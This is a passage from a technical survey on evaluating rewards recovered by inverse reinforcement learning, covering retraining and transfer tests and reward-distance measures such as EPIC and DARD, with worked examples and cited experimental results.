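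The Mirage result shows that the rollout method can detect errors in places that neither an expert nor an agent moving at random is likely to visit. Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. An agent trained on Mirage seeks high rewards, and its return of −30.4 reveals the error.

In the table's results with the wall moved, policies trained on the preference reward scored higher (−5.04) than those trained on the true reward (−6.59), and the confidence intervals do not account for the gap. No policy can outscore the optimal policy for the true reward, so training on the true reward must have stopped short of the optimum. The score from training on the true reward is therefore a useful reference but not an upper limit.

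### Experiments on retraining

McKinney and colleagues studied what makes retraining fail in preference learning rather than IRL, but their method also trains a reward and a policy together. In each round, the current policy produces short stretches of behaviour, a simulated judge compares pairs of them using the true reward, and the algorithm updates the learned reward and then the policy.

On Half-Cheetah, they kept the number of comparisons at 2,000 and varied how long the policy trained between rounds, so that total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each reward. More training improved the policy that had learned alongside the reward but made the new policies worse. Ranking the settings by the original policy's performance would therefore have put them in roughly the wrong order for reusing the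 reward.

McKinney and colleagues think the cause is the data. A policy that trains for longer becomes good early, so most of the comparisons are between two stretches of good behaviour. The learned reward then contains little information about how to get from bad behaviour to good, which a new policy needs at the start. This remains a hypothesis, and in a 10-by-10 gridworld, longer training did not noticeably harm the new policies.

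A second experiment shows that the design of the reward model matters. A wall with a narrow gap divides a 20-by-20 grid into an inside half and an outside half, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. The original policy, which trained alongside the reward model, spent most of its time inside, so the data contained little about the outside. A single neural network sometimes assigned high rewards to outside cells, and many of the new policies went to them and earned almost nothing. Others did much better than the original policy. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original one trained with the same reward. Averaging hardly affected the original policies, so a benchmark that scored only those would have missed the improvement.

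Some methods avoid these failures. McKinney and colleagues cite f-IRL, a 2020 algorithm by Ni and colleagues whose retrained policies matched the expert. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeats the retraining test on a method that starts from a flawed reward and corrects it using feedback. New policies trained with different seeds were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic.

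In the glucose task, however, performance fell when the new policies trained for many more steps than the method had used while correcting the reward. The paper recommends retraining for the same number of steps as before. This is sensible advice for users, but a benchmark should be stricter, because a reward that works only if training stops in time still has a fault that a stronger training algorithm would expose. A better benchmark would plot the true return against the number of retraining steps, continuing well past the number used during correction. If the true return falls while the return under the recovered reward rises, the policy is exploiting an error in the reward.

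### Transfer tests

A transfer test retrains the policy after a change to the dynamics or the starting states. Fu and colleagues ran three such tests for AIRL. In each, they learned a reward in a training environment, froze it, and optimised a new policy for it in a test environment.

The simplest test used small random MDPs with a new set of transition probabilities. The policy trained on the state-only reward performed the same as one trained on the true reward. The policy trained on the reward that could also depend on the action did only slightly better than random, because that reward had come to represent the advantage of each action in the old environment.

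Another test used the maze that Gleave and colleagues later adopted. The agent had to go around the wall on the left during training, but the opening was on the right at test time. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Rewards that could depend on the action encouraged the agent to take its old path, which was now blocked, and the policy copied from GAIL scored −29.9. GAN-GCL, an older adversarial method that evaluates whole trajectories, scored −40.2 with a reward on states and actions and −41.8 with a state-only reward. Restricting the reward to states therefore does not help an algorithm that fails to learn the task.

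In the disabled ant test, Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled the ant's two front legs. The original ant runs sideways, but the policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward turned to face forward and crawled with its hind legs, which no demonstration showed. It scored 130, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 316. The two versions of GAN-GCL scored −45 and −43, so AIRL's reward clearly did transfer in part. Both the AIRL and true-reward policies had the same body and training algorithm, so the difficulty of the new body alone cannot explain the gap between them, and the recovered reward must either favour worse behaviour or be harder to optimise.

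### Why state-only rewards transfer

Fu and colleagues call a recovered reward disentangled with respect to a set of dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under all dynamics in the set. They prove that a state-only reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics if it produces the optimal policy in the training environment and if the true reward and the dynamics meet the conditions given in the first section.

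The proof starts from the fact that two rewards with the same maximum causal entropy policy differ by a shaping term γf(s') − f(s), averaged over next states. Both rewards depend only on the state, so the shaping term must be the same for every action in a state. With deterministic dynamics, f must therefore be equal in all states the agent can reach from s in one step. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can reach both in one step, or if a chain of such links joins them. If all states are linked, f is the same everywhere and the two rewards differ only by a constant. With random dynamics, the averages could agree even though f differs between states, so the argument is less secure.

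A grid coloured like a chessboard shows what can go wrong without these links. Suppose every action moves the agent to a neighbouring cell, which is always the other colour, so no state can reach cells of both colours in one step. With a discount of 0.9, an algorithm can add 9 to the reward of every white cell and subtract 10 from every black one without changing any of the agent's choices. If the true reward is 1 at a black goal cell and 0 elsewhere, the recovered reward is then −9 at the goal and 9 at every white cell. If the test environment also lets the agent stand still, a new policy trained on this reward will stop on a white cell instead of at the goal.

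Adding a stay-in-place action during training prevents this. Many gridworlds already avoid the problem because an agent that walks into an outer wall stays where it is, which links the two colours.

Fu and colleagues also claim the converse, that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state. As stated, this is too strong, because potential shaping can depend on the next state and still leave the optimal policies unchanged under any dynamics. The claim does hold for rewards that depend only on the state and action. If every action leads to the same next state, a true reward that depends only on the state makes all actions equally good, so a recovered reward that favours some actions would change the optimal policy.

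Restricting the reward to states hurts imitation when the true reward depends on the action. On the ordinary Half-Cheetah task, which normally penalizes large movements, Fu and colleagues' state-only version of AIRL scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted version. Researchers will choose the unrestricted reward for imitation and the state-only reward for transfer, so a benchmark should require both scores from the same reward.

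The PointMaze results show why a transfer score needs a same-environment score beside it. Fu and colleagues found that the state-only reward transferred to the new maze, but the one that Gleave and colleagues trained scored −22.7 there. That reward had already produced poor policies in the original maze. The theorem requires the recovered reward to produce the optimal policy in the training environment, so it did not apply, and the score with the wall moved is weak evidence about transfer. The result also does not show that AIRL usually fails, because Gleave and colleagues tested a single state-only reward and the two studies used different code and training algorithms.

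### Designing a change that reveals errors

Even a reward that fits the training data almost perfectly can fail when the environment changes. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained reward models directly on the true reward values along an expert's trajectories, which is a much easier problem than IRL. In one gridworld, the learned reward closely matched the true one on transitions from the training environment. They then examined which parts of the image affected the model's output and concluded that it had learned a different rule. They described a new environment with an object that destroys the goal, where an agent following the learned reward would go to that object and earn a true return of zero.

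That change worked as a test because they found out what the model had learned, then built an environment where it would matter. Designers who choose changes without looking at the reward can easily pick harmless ones, like blocking B or C in the three-state example. In an extreme case described by Gleave and colleagues, the environment moves the agent to a random state whatever it does, so all policies have the same return and every reward passes. The constant-reward controls from the previous section would show that such a test is too easy.

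The choice of environments also affects what an algorithm can learn. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the algorithm choose the dynamics under which the expert gives its demonstrations. The algorithm first cycles through all the available dynamics to estimate the reward reliably, then picks those that will most reduce its remaining uncertainty.

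The three-state example shows why this can save data. With B blocked, the expert still goes to A, so the demonstration adds no information about B and C. With A blocked, the expert goes to B, which immediately shows that it prefers B to C. Villin and colleagues prove a bound on the number of demonstrations needed for the reward to transfer to any dynamics, and the rate does not depend on how many dynamics are available. They also report that the method needed significantly fewer demonstrations in their experiments. To compare it fairly with other algorithms, a benchmark should give each one the same total number of demonstrations and keep the test dynamics out of the set the algorithm can choose from.

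Many papers still do not test transfer. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* presents an algorithm that never trains a policy while learning the reward, so there is no generator whose score it could report. For its maze and kitchen tasks, the paper trains a new policy on the frozen reward, which is a sound design. But it scores this policy in the original environment, so these results do not support its description of the rewards as "transferable".

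### When behaviour is all that matters

McKinney and colleagues accept that this retraining is unnecessary in one case. If a policy only has to work passably well in the exact environment where it trained, good behaviour is enough, whatever reward produced it, and users can keep the policy and throw the reward away.

When the goal is only a policy that imitates well, the right score is the return of the generator, the policy trained alongside the reward, and the right competitors are behavioural cloning and GAIL. Fu and colleagues found almost no difference between AIRL and GAIL on four standard imitation tasks, so recovering a reward brought no clear benefit there. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method which succeeds only by this score does not really learn a reward function, but learns a policy with a reward that merely helps during training. A benchmark that scores only generators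 should therefore present its results as a comparison of imitation methods.

The objection fails once someone optimises the reward again. This matters even when the environment stays the same, since the PointMaze rewards failed in the same maze where AIRL had learned them. Users may want to retrain with a better training algorithm or a different policy network architecture.

Scoring the policy also fails when the goal is to learn the reward itself. A psychologist who uses IRL to find out what motivates an animal may never train a policy for practical use. If the animal's true values for A, B and C are 10, 5 and 0, recovered values of 10, 0 and 5 predict its behaviour perfectly as long as A is available, but they wrongly imply that it prefers C to B.

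It is reasonable to judge a reward that people only want to optimise by the behaviour it produces in all the environments where someone might use it. If a recovered reward led to zero regret under every possible set of dynamics and starting states, its remaining differences from the true reward could do no harm. But nobody can run all those tests. Suppose an agent has ten possible destinations, and the recovered reward gets only the order of the worst two wrong. There are 1,013 combinations of at least two open destinations, and the error affects the agent's choice only when the worst two are the only ones open. At 16 minutes per policy, testing every combination would take more than eleven days for a single seed, while comparing the recovered and true values of the ten destinations would reveal the error immediately.

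## Measuring the distance between two rewards directly

A benchmark has both the true reward and the recovered one, so it can compare them without training a policy. The designer has to decide which differences the comparison should ignore and which transitions it should cover. Simple measures ignore the wrong differences. EPIC, the most widely known alternative, correctly ignores differences in shaping and scale, but its results can depend heavily on the choice of transitions.

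### Simple measures and where they go wrong

The L2 distance is the root mean square difference between two rewards over some distribution of transitions. In the two-state world from the second section, the true reward R gives 0, 1, 0 and 1 for the moves 1→1, 1→2, 2→1 and 2→2. If the four moves are equally likely, 0.01R and −0.01R are 0.014 apart, even though they rank all policies in opposite orders. The equivalent shaped reward from that section, 0, 3, −4 and −1, is 2.45 away from R.

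The Pearson correlation ρ between two rewards doesn't depend on their scale, because it subtracts each reward's mean and divides by its standard deviation. It is therefore −1 for 0.01R and −0.01R, which are exact opposites. (The cosine similarity that Zhu and colleagues reported is also unaffected by scale, but it changes when a constant is added to a reward.) Gleave and colleagues convert the correlation into the Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

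Shaping still changes this measure. The correlation between R and its shaped version is 0.6, which gives a distance of 0.447. If the potential of state 2 is −4 instead of 4, the shaped reward becomes 0, −1, 4 and 3, and the correlation falls to −0.24, so an algorithm could recover a reward equivalent to the true one and still have a negative correlation with it.

IRL papers have still used plain correlation. Li and Burdick (2017), in *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration*, tested an algorithm that updates its reward after every observed action. They plotted the correlation between the recovered and true rewards over 150,000 state-action pairs in a gridworld and in Objectworld. Their rewards depended only on the state where the agent lands, and the EPIC formula below shows that correlation is a sound choice for such rewards.

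Another approach is to compare returns instead of rewards. Earlier papers had plotted each episode's return under a learned reward against its return under the true one. Gleave and colleagues turned such plots into a baseline called episode return correlation (ERC), which is the Pearson distance between the two sets of returns. If every episode starts in the same state and continues indefinitely, shaping shifts all the returns by the same amount, so it doesn't change the correlation.

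With several starting states, the shift varies between episodes. In the two-state world, the shaping lowers every return from state 2 by 4 and leaves returns from state 1 unchanged. Over the eight episodes that the four deterministic policies produce from the two starting states, the ERC distance between R and its shaped version is 0.61. Larger potentials can move the distance to almost any value in its range. If two unrelated rewards both receive the same huge potential, their returns depend almost entirely on the starting state and the distance approaches 0. It approaches 1 if the potentials are huge but opposite in sign.

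The remaining baseline, nearest point in equivalence class (NPEC), searches for the shaping and positive scaling that bring one reward as close as possible to the other. It then divides the resulting distance by the distance left after the same search starting from an all-zero reward. Scaling both rewards during the search would make the measure useless, because shrinking any two rewards towards zero makes the distance between them arbitrarily small.

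NPEC handles equivalent rewards correctly in principle, and in a small MDP a computer can find the minimum exactly. In a larger one, gradient descent has to search over a scale, a constant and a neural network that represents the potential. If it stops short of the minimum, the numerator and denominator are both too large, so the result may be too high or too low.

NPEC can also depend on the order of the rewards. Suppose an agent never leaves whichever of two states it starts in and there is no discounting, so shaping has no effect. Reward A gives 0 and 2 in the two states, and reward B gives 1 in both. Using average absolute differences, the rescaling of A closest to B gives 0 and 1. It is half as far from B as the all-zero reward is, so NPEC is 0.5. When B is rescaled to match A instead, no positive multiple of B is closer to A than the all-zero reward is, so NPEC is 1.

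### How EPIC works

Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) avoids the search. It converts each reward to a standard form that is the same for all shaped versions, a step called canonicalisation, and then measures the Pearson distance between the results. Gleave and colleagues define the canonical form of a reward R as

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

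The capital letters inside the expectation stand for random draws. S and S' come independently from a chosen distribution over states, and A comes from a chosen distribution over actions.

If m(s) is the average reward for leaving state s when the action and the next state are random, and M is the average of m over all states, then the canonical reward is R(s, a, s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γM. Apart from the constant −γM, this is R with potential shaping, where the potential is m.

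Shaping cancels out because it also changes m. Adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward lowers m(s) by Φ(s), apart from a constant. The term −m(s) therefore rises by Φ(s) and γm(s') falls by γΦ(s'), which cancels what the shaping added. The last term, −γM, removes the remaining constants.

In the two-state world with uniform distributions, the shaped reward has averages of m(1) = 1.5, m(2) = −2.5 and M = −0.5. The canonical reward for 1→2 is therefore 3 + 0.5 × (−2.5) − 1.5 − 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.5. For the true reward, all three averages are 0.5, and the same move gets 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.5. The other moves also agree:

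| Move | True reward | Canonical form | Shaped reward | Canonical form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1→1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1→2 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 2→1 | 0 | −0.5 | −4 | −0.5 |
| 2→2 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

The canonical rewards are identical, so their correlation is 1 and the EPIC distance is 0.

EPIC needs a third distribution to compute the correlation, the coverage distribution, which determines how much each transition counts. In this example, it weights the four moves equally. The state and action distributions affect only the canonical forms. In practice, researchers often sample transitions for the coverage distribution and take the states and actions from the same sample.

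The reward of 1, 1, 0 and 3 from the second section has the same optimal policies as R but misranks some other policies. To show what EPIC adds, the table gives the distance from R for this reward, the shaped reward and the negative of R. NPEC uses squared differences.

| Reward compared with R | L2 | Plain Pearson distance | ERC | NPEC | EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped: 0, 3, −4, −1 | 2.45 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |
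| Misranks some policies: 1, 1, 0, 3 | 1.12 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Reversed: 0, −1, 0, −1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

L2, plain Pearson distance and ERC all place the faulty reward closer to R than the equivalent reward is. EPIC and exact NPEC rank the three correctly. The rollout method would not distinguish between the first two, because an optimal policy for either has zero regret.

Plain correlation is enough when the rewards depend only on the state where the agent lands. In that case, m in the formula is the same for every state, so canonicalisation only subtracts a constant and the EPIC distance equals the Pearson distance between the original rewards. The correlations that Li and Burdick reported can therefore be converted into EPIC distances, provided that all states are weighted equally.

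EPIC is a pseudometric, meaning it can be zero between two different rewards but is otherwise an ordinary distance. It is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two rewards is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Gleave and colleagues point out that this can save work when the true reward is hard to query. A benchmark's designer can fit a substitute that is easier to query and check once that it is within, say, 0.02 of the true reward. A recovered reward 0.10 from the substitute is then at most 0.12 from the true reward.

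The averages in the canonical form include transitions that may be impossible under the environment's dynamics. This keeps the formula independent of any one environment, but it also means EPIC counts S'-redistribution as an error.

In an environment with continuous states, researchers estimate EPIC from samples. They draw one batch of transitions for the correlation and another batch of states and actions for the averages, then evaluate the reward on every combination. Gleave and colleagues used 32,768 samples in each batch, which requires about a billion reward evaluations. These evaluations take little computation compared with simulating an environment, but the accuracy of the averages depends on the samples. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) analyses the shaping that remains when the samples contain too few of the transitions needed to cancel it.

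### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove an upper limit on the regret of following the optimal policy for the recovered reward instead of the optimal policy for the true reward R. With D as the EPIC distance, the regret under the true reward is at most

16K‖R‖₂D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖₂ is the root mean square of the true reward over the coverage distribution. The constant K measures how well that distribution covers the two optimal policies' behaviour. At every time step, the probability that either policy makes a given transition must be at most K times that transition's probability under the coverage distribution. If the coverage distribution assigns a probability of 1% to a transition that one of the policies is certain to make at some time step, K must be at least 100. If it assigns zero, no K is large enough and the theorem gives no guarantee.

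For any single policy, the expected rewards at each step under two reward functions differ by at most K times the functions' average absolute difference over the coverage distribution. Summing the discounted steps gives the factor 1/(1 − γ), and comparing returns for both optimal policies gives a factor of 2. The average absolute difference is at most the L2 distance, which is twice the EPIC distance when both rewards are in canonical form and scaled to the same size. Undoing the scaling introduces the size of the canonical reward, which adds a factor of 4 because it combines four reward terms.

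The theorem's limit on regret is very loose even in the two-state example. With R, K is 4 because an optimal policy is certain to make one of the four equally weighted moves. The root mean square reward is 0.71 and 1/(1 − γ) is 2, so the limit is about 90 times the EPIC distance. No policy can lose more than 2, so the limit is useful only when the distance is below about 0.022. For the reward that misranks some policies, the limit is 31 and the actual regret is zero. In larger environments with a uniform coverage distribution, K can be as high as the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 40,000 for 100 states and four actions.

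The theorem is more useful in the limit. As the distance goes to zero, so does the regret, for any dynamics and starting states, as long as the coverage distribution includes the transitions that the optimal policies make there. The rollout method gives no such guarantee for environments where nobody has run it. The theorem applies only to exactly optimal policies, so it does not cover a policy whose training stops early. A version for continuous environments replaces K with a measure of how far the policies' transitions lie from the coverage distribution, and requires that the rewards do not change too abruptly.

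No reward distance can give a matching lower limit on regret in every environment. Regret is always zero in the previous section's environment that moves the agent to a random state, so a distance that guaranteed some minimum regret there would have to be zero for every pair of rewards. A large EPIC distance is therefore a warning that the recovered reward could lead to bad behaviour in some environment, not evidence that it does so in the benchmark's own.

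### Accuracy and computing time on PointMass

Gleave and colleagues first tested the distances on rewards they wrote by hand, so they knew in advance which pairs were equivalent. On PointMass, where an agent accelerates left or right along a line, a sparse reward pays 1 within 0.05 of the origin. A dense version adds the change in the agent's distance from the origin, which is a form of shaping. Both rewards come with and without a penalty for strong acceleration. A fifth reward is the negative of the distance from the origin.

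EPIC gave the equivalent pairs distances below 0.001. NPEC gave one of these pairs 0.58 because gradient descent did not find the right shaping, and ERC gave it 0.56 because the starting state varies. The times are for all 25 comparisons between the five rewards:

| Method | Computing time | Widest 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC, 4,096 samples per batch | 17 seconds | 0.023 |
| EPIC, 32,768 samples per batch | 1.9 hours | 0.006 |
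| ERC | 23 minutes | 0.016 |
| NPEC | 8.3 hours | 0.316 |
| Training policies, three seeds per reward | 4.1 hours | – |

The paper reports NPEC's running time as 31 hours in the main text but 8.3 hours in the appendix. Either way, NPEC took longer than training policies, which removes the main practical reason to use a distance. The full version of EPIC saved only about half the time of policy training, but it used 30 seeds. The quick version is accurate enough to distinguish rewards that differ by a few hundredths.

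On HalfCheetah and Hopper, NPEC often exceeded 1, which is impossible for the exact measure, and many of its confidence intervals were wider than 0.2. ERC did better there because all the rewards had similar shaping. On Hopper, EPIC gave a distance of about 0.71 between any reward for running and any reward for backflipping, while ERC also reflected the direction of movement, giving lower distances when both rewarded the same direction. ERC can therefore be a useful second measure in an environment where the designer knows that shaping is not a problem.

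### PointMaze and the reward built to deceive

The next experiment used the PointMaze rewards whose retrained policies the previous section described. Gleave and colleagues computed each reward's distance from the true one under three coverage distributions. One came from a policy that acts at random and one from an expert. The third, a mixture, switches between the two policies with a probability of 5% at each step, so each stretch of expert or random behaviour lasts about 20 steps on average. The table shows EPIC distances multiplied by 1,000:

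| Reward | Random coverage | Expert coverage | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, compared with itself | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 |
| Preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 |
| AIRL, state only | 572 | 520 | 404 |
| AIRL, state and action | 776 | 930 | 894 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 |

The four learned rewards ranked in the same order under all three distributions, and no distance changed by as much as a factor of two. The other measures were far less stable. Under random coverage, the NPEC distance from the true reward was 96 times as large for the state-only AIRL reward as for the preference reward, but under expert coverage it was only twice as large. For ERC, the ratio fell from 22 to about 1.5.

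The distances agree with the policy returns in the previous section, where only the regression and preference rewards produced good new policies in either maze. All the distances were computed from transitions in the original maze, but they also predicted performance in the other one. Gleave and colleagues also measured distance and regret at intermediate points during reward training, and found that the two rose and fell together.

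This is good evidence that EPIC can separate accurate rewards from very inaccurate ones, but weak evidence about smaller differences. Almost any reasonable measure should detect the wide gap between the learned rewards at 0.1 or below and those at 0.4 or above. The comparison also favoured regression and preference learning, which trained on transitions from a coverage distribution, labelled with the true reward. AIRL learned from expert demonstrations and its own generator's behaviour, so the test included transitions it had hardly seen.

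Mirage, the misleading reward with a false goal on the far side of the wall, is a much harder test for EPIC. Under expert coverage, its distance is 0.05, the same as the sampling error when the true reward is compared with itself. Under random coverage, its distance is 17, which would make it the best reward in the table. Only the mixture gives it a large distance, 397, because the expert part takes the agent around the wall and the random part then makes it wander off the direct route.

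A large reward error adds little to the EPIC distance if it occurs on transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. Suppose a recovered reward's canonical form is correct except on a small share of transitions, where the error is five times the standard deviation of the true canonical reward and unrelated to it. If those transitions make up 5% of the coverage distribution, the EPIC distance is about 0.40. If they make up 0.01%, it is about 0.025. In either case, a policy trained on the recovered reward might spend nearly all its time on those transitions.

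### Choosing the coverage distribution

The regret guarantee requires coverage of the transitions that the optimal policies for the true and recovered rewards make. Nobody knows which transitions the policy for the recovered reward will make before training it, so Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of all plausible transitions. In a small MDP, a designer can include every possible transition. In a larger one, a mixture like the one used on PointMaze is a reasonable start.

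Coverage can also be too broad or badly placed. Gleave and colleagues tried four deliberately poor distributions on PointMaze:

- Shuffled samples combine states, actions and next states from a random policy's behaviour independently, so many transitions are impossible.
- Random numbers replace the states and next states altogether.
- A "jail" confines a random policy to a tiny square that excludes the goal.
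- A bad policy goes to the corner opposite the goal.

The jail distribution distorted the distances most. Under it, the regression reward, which had produced good policies, got a distance of 0.705, almost exactly what an unrelated reward would get. This is probably because the true reward varies very little inside the square, so small errors dominate the correlation. The bad policy's distribution reversed the order of the two AIRL rewards. In the paper's text, only one distribution is listed as changing the EPIC ranking, but the distances in its appendix show that both the jail and the bad policy changed it. None of the four distributions revealed the problem with Mirage, whose distance never exceeded 0.043.

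The distributions used for canonicalisation should also be broad. Gleave and colleagues prove that an error of size λ in the reward for a single transition from s to s' changes the shaping that canonicalisation applies by at most λ(1 + γp(s))q(a)p(s'), where p is the probability of a state and q the probability of an action. With 100 equally likely states, four equally likely actions and γ = 0.99, an error of 10 changes the shaping by at most 0.025. If the two states each have a probability of 0.5 instead, the same error can change the shaping by 1.9 and distort the comparison of unrelated transitions.

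A benchmark that already uses the rollout method has a better source of transitions than random behaviour. It can pool the transitions from policies retrained on all the recovered rewards, including those from early in training when the policies are still exploring, and add them to the mixture. An agent trained on Mirage goes to the false goal, so the sample would include transitions where Mirage is wrong. The pooled distribution should be the same for every algorithm, because differences in coverage could change the ranking. If the benchmark includes a transfer test, the sample should also contain transitions from the changed environment.

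Designers can check a coverage distribution before using it. The measured distance from the true reward to itself shows the sampling error, and the distances to random rewards give a baseline for uninformative rewards. A decoy like Mirage, which has one false goal in a place the expert avoids, tests whether the sample covers such places. Results under two or three distributions are more informative than a single number, because a large change between them points to an error in a particular part of the environment.

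EPIC distances do not grow in proportion to the loss of correlation. A distance of 0.1 corresponds to a correlation of 0.98, 0.2 to 0.92 and 0.4 to 0.68. A distance of 0.7 means that the canonical rewards are almost uncorrelated, although it may look like partial success on a scale from 0 to 1.

### EPIC in later work

Researchers have also used EPIC on rewards that don't come from demonstrations. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, took rewards from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a sentence. To teach a simulated humanoid to kneel, for example, they rewarded it for how well its image matched the description "a humanoid robot kneeling".

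The simulator has no true reward for kneeling, so Rocamonde and colleagues instead used states that people had labelled as showing the goal or not. The EPIC distance is low when the CLIP reward clearly separates the two groups. Rocamonde and colleagues report that the distance correlated well with the performance of policies trained on the reward, so comparing many versions of a reward model took little computation. The labelled states are the coverage distribution here, so an odd pose that CLIP scores highly could go undetected if nobody had included it, as Mirage did on PointMaze.

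Some recent papers on learning from demonstrations report EPIC distances. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) infers separate rewards from demonstrations that follow different strategies. On four MuJoCo tasks, its rewards were closer to the true reward than those of the competing method Ess-InfoGAIL. In a fifth task, a robot arm reaches for a target, and the true reward depends on how far the fingertip is from the target, not on how the arm bends. A reward recovered for one way of bending the arm was far from the true reward under EPIC because it penalised the other ways. Taking the highest value among the separate rewards at each point lowered the EPIC distance. A high EPIC distance can therefore mean that an algorithm has learned one expert's style as well as the goal.

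*Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) defines a version of EPIC for rewards that depend only on camera images. Nobody appears to have counted how many IRL papers from 2025 and 2026 report the distance, so these examples do not show that it has become standard. Several recent papers in earlier sections evaluated their rewards by policy returns or success rates, which cannot reveal errors in situations the policy never encounters.

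Kim, Yoo and Woo (2024) also use EPIC within an IRL algorithm, in *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation*. They start with demonstrations from two experts who weigh the same goals differently, such as a driver who values speed and one who saves fuel. They learn a reward for each expert, then train new rewards at chosen EPIC distances from these two, which produces policies for intermediate preferences. The method measures distances only between learned rewards, so it never uses the true reward.

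*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) provides the clearest recent evidence against using EPIC to predict policy scores. It studies methods in which a language model writes reward code, trains a policy on it, and revises the code based on the results. The environment's original reward is hidden from the model, much as it would be in IRL. The paper measures the EPIC distance between the original reward and the best reward from each round, using ten simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World and four MuJoCo tasks.

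Average distances between the written rewards and the originals were 0.2 to 0.3 on the robot-arm tasks and 0.3 to 0.45 on the MuJoCo tasks, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for random rewards. The written rewards therefore had a lot in common with the originals, but distance barely predicted which rewards produced better policies. The rank correlation between distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on MuJoCo, whereas a useful predictor would have a strongly negative correlation. Further rounds of revision did not generally bring the rewards closer to the originals. On the robot-arm tasks, the distance fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task and rose in ten.

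This conflicts with the PointMaze results less directly than it may seem. The PointMaze distances ranged from 0.03 to 0.93 and included both excellent and nearly useless rewards, whereas most of the written rewards fell within a much narrower range. The written rewards were also meant to make learning fast, and a reward that differs from the original may be easier to train on. On the robot-arm tasks, the benchmark score was the rate of task success rather than the return under the original reward, so the distance and the score were based on different objectives.

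The coverage distribution may also explain the weak relationship. All the transitions came from a competent policy, so the distances ignored mistakes in the states that an untrained policy visits first. The same kind of coverage gave Mirage a perfect score. Repeating the measurement with a mixture of competent and random behaviour would show how much the choice of transitions contributes.

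## Reward distances that use the environment's dynamics

The averages in EPIC's canonical form include transitions that the environment cannot produce. This does little harm when both rewards are formulas with sensible values everywhere. But a recovered reward is often a neural network trained only on real behaviour, and its output on other transitions is arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. The training data contains nothing like this, so the network's reward for it is probably wrong but still affects the distance.

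### Rewards that differ only on impossible transitions

Suppose the two actions in the two-state world are "go to 1" and "go to 2", and each always leads to the state it names. One reward pays 1 for landing in state 2. Another pays 1 for choosing "go to 2". The agent lands in state 2 exactly when it chooses to, so the two rewards agree on everything that can happen. They disagree only on combinations that cannot occur. From either starting state, these are the values:

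| Action | Next state | Possible? | Landing reward | Choice reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to 1 | 1 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Go to 1 | 2 | No | 1 | 0 |
| Go to 2 | 1 | No | 0 | 1 |
| Go to 2 | 2 | Yes | 1 | 1 |

With uniform coverage of all eight combinations of state, action and next state, canonicalisation only subtracts a constant from each reward. The correlation between the two rewards is zero, so their EPIC distance is √(1/2) ≈ 0.71, the same as for unrelated rewards.

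If the coverage distribution includes only the four possible moves, the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. Restricting coverage this way doesn't always work, because coverage affects only the final correlation, and the averages in the canonical form still include impossible transitions.

For example, suppose a network reproduces the landing reward perfectly, except that it outputs 9 instead of 1 for an impossible transition, in which an agent in state 1 chooses "go to 1" but lands in state 2. This error raises the average reward for leaving state 1 from 0.5 to 2.5. With γ = 0.5, the canonical values of the moves 1→1, 1→2, 2→1 and 2→2 become −2, −2, 0 and 0, while those of the true reward are −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. The correlation is zero, so the EPIC distance is again 0.71, even though the coverage contains only real moves and the network would train a perfect policy.

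### DARD

Wulfe and colleagues' alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), keeps EPIC's Pearson distance but changes the averages. It requires a transition model, which predicts the next state from a state and an action. The transformed reward is

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')]

DARD's formula resembles EPIC's, but S' is a state the agent could reach from s, and S'' is one it could reach from s'. Suppose an agent in a corridor of numbered cells steps from cell 5 to cell 6. EPIC averages over jumps from these cells to every cell in the corridor. In DARD, the first average covers steps from 6 to 5 or 7, and the second covers steps from 5 to 4 or 6. The last average combines a cell near 5 with a cell near 6, so it still includes an impossible jump from 4 to 7. Such jumps are short, though, and a network is more likely to give them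 reasonable values than it is for EPIC's longer jumps.

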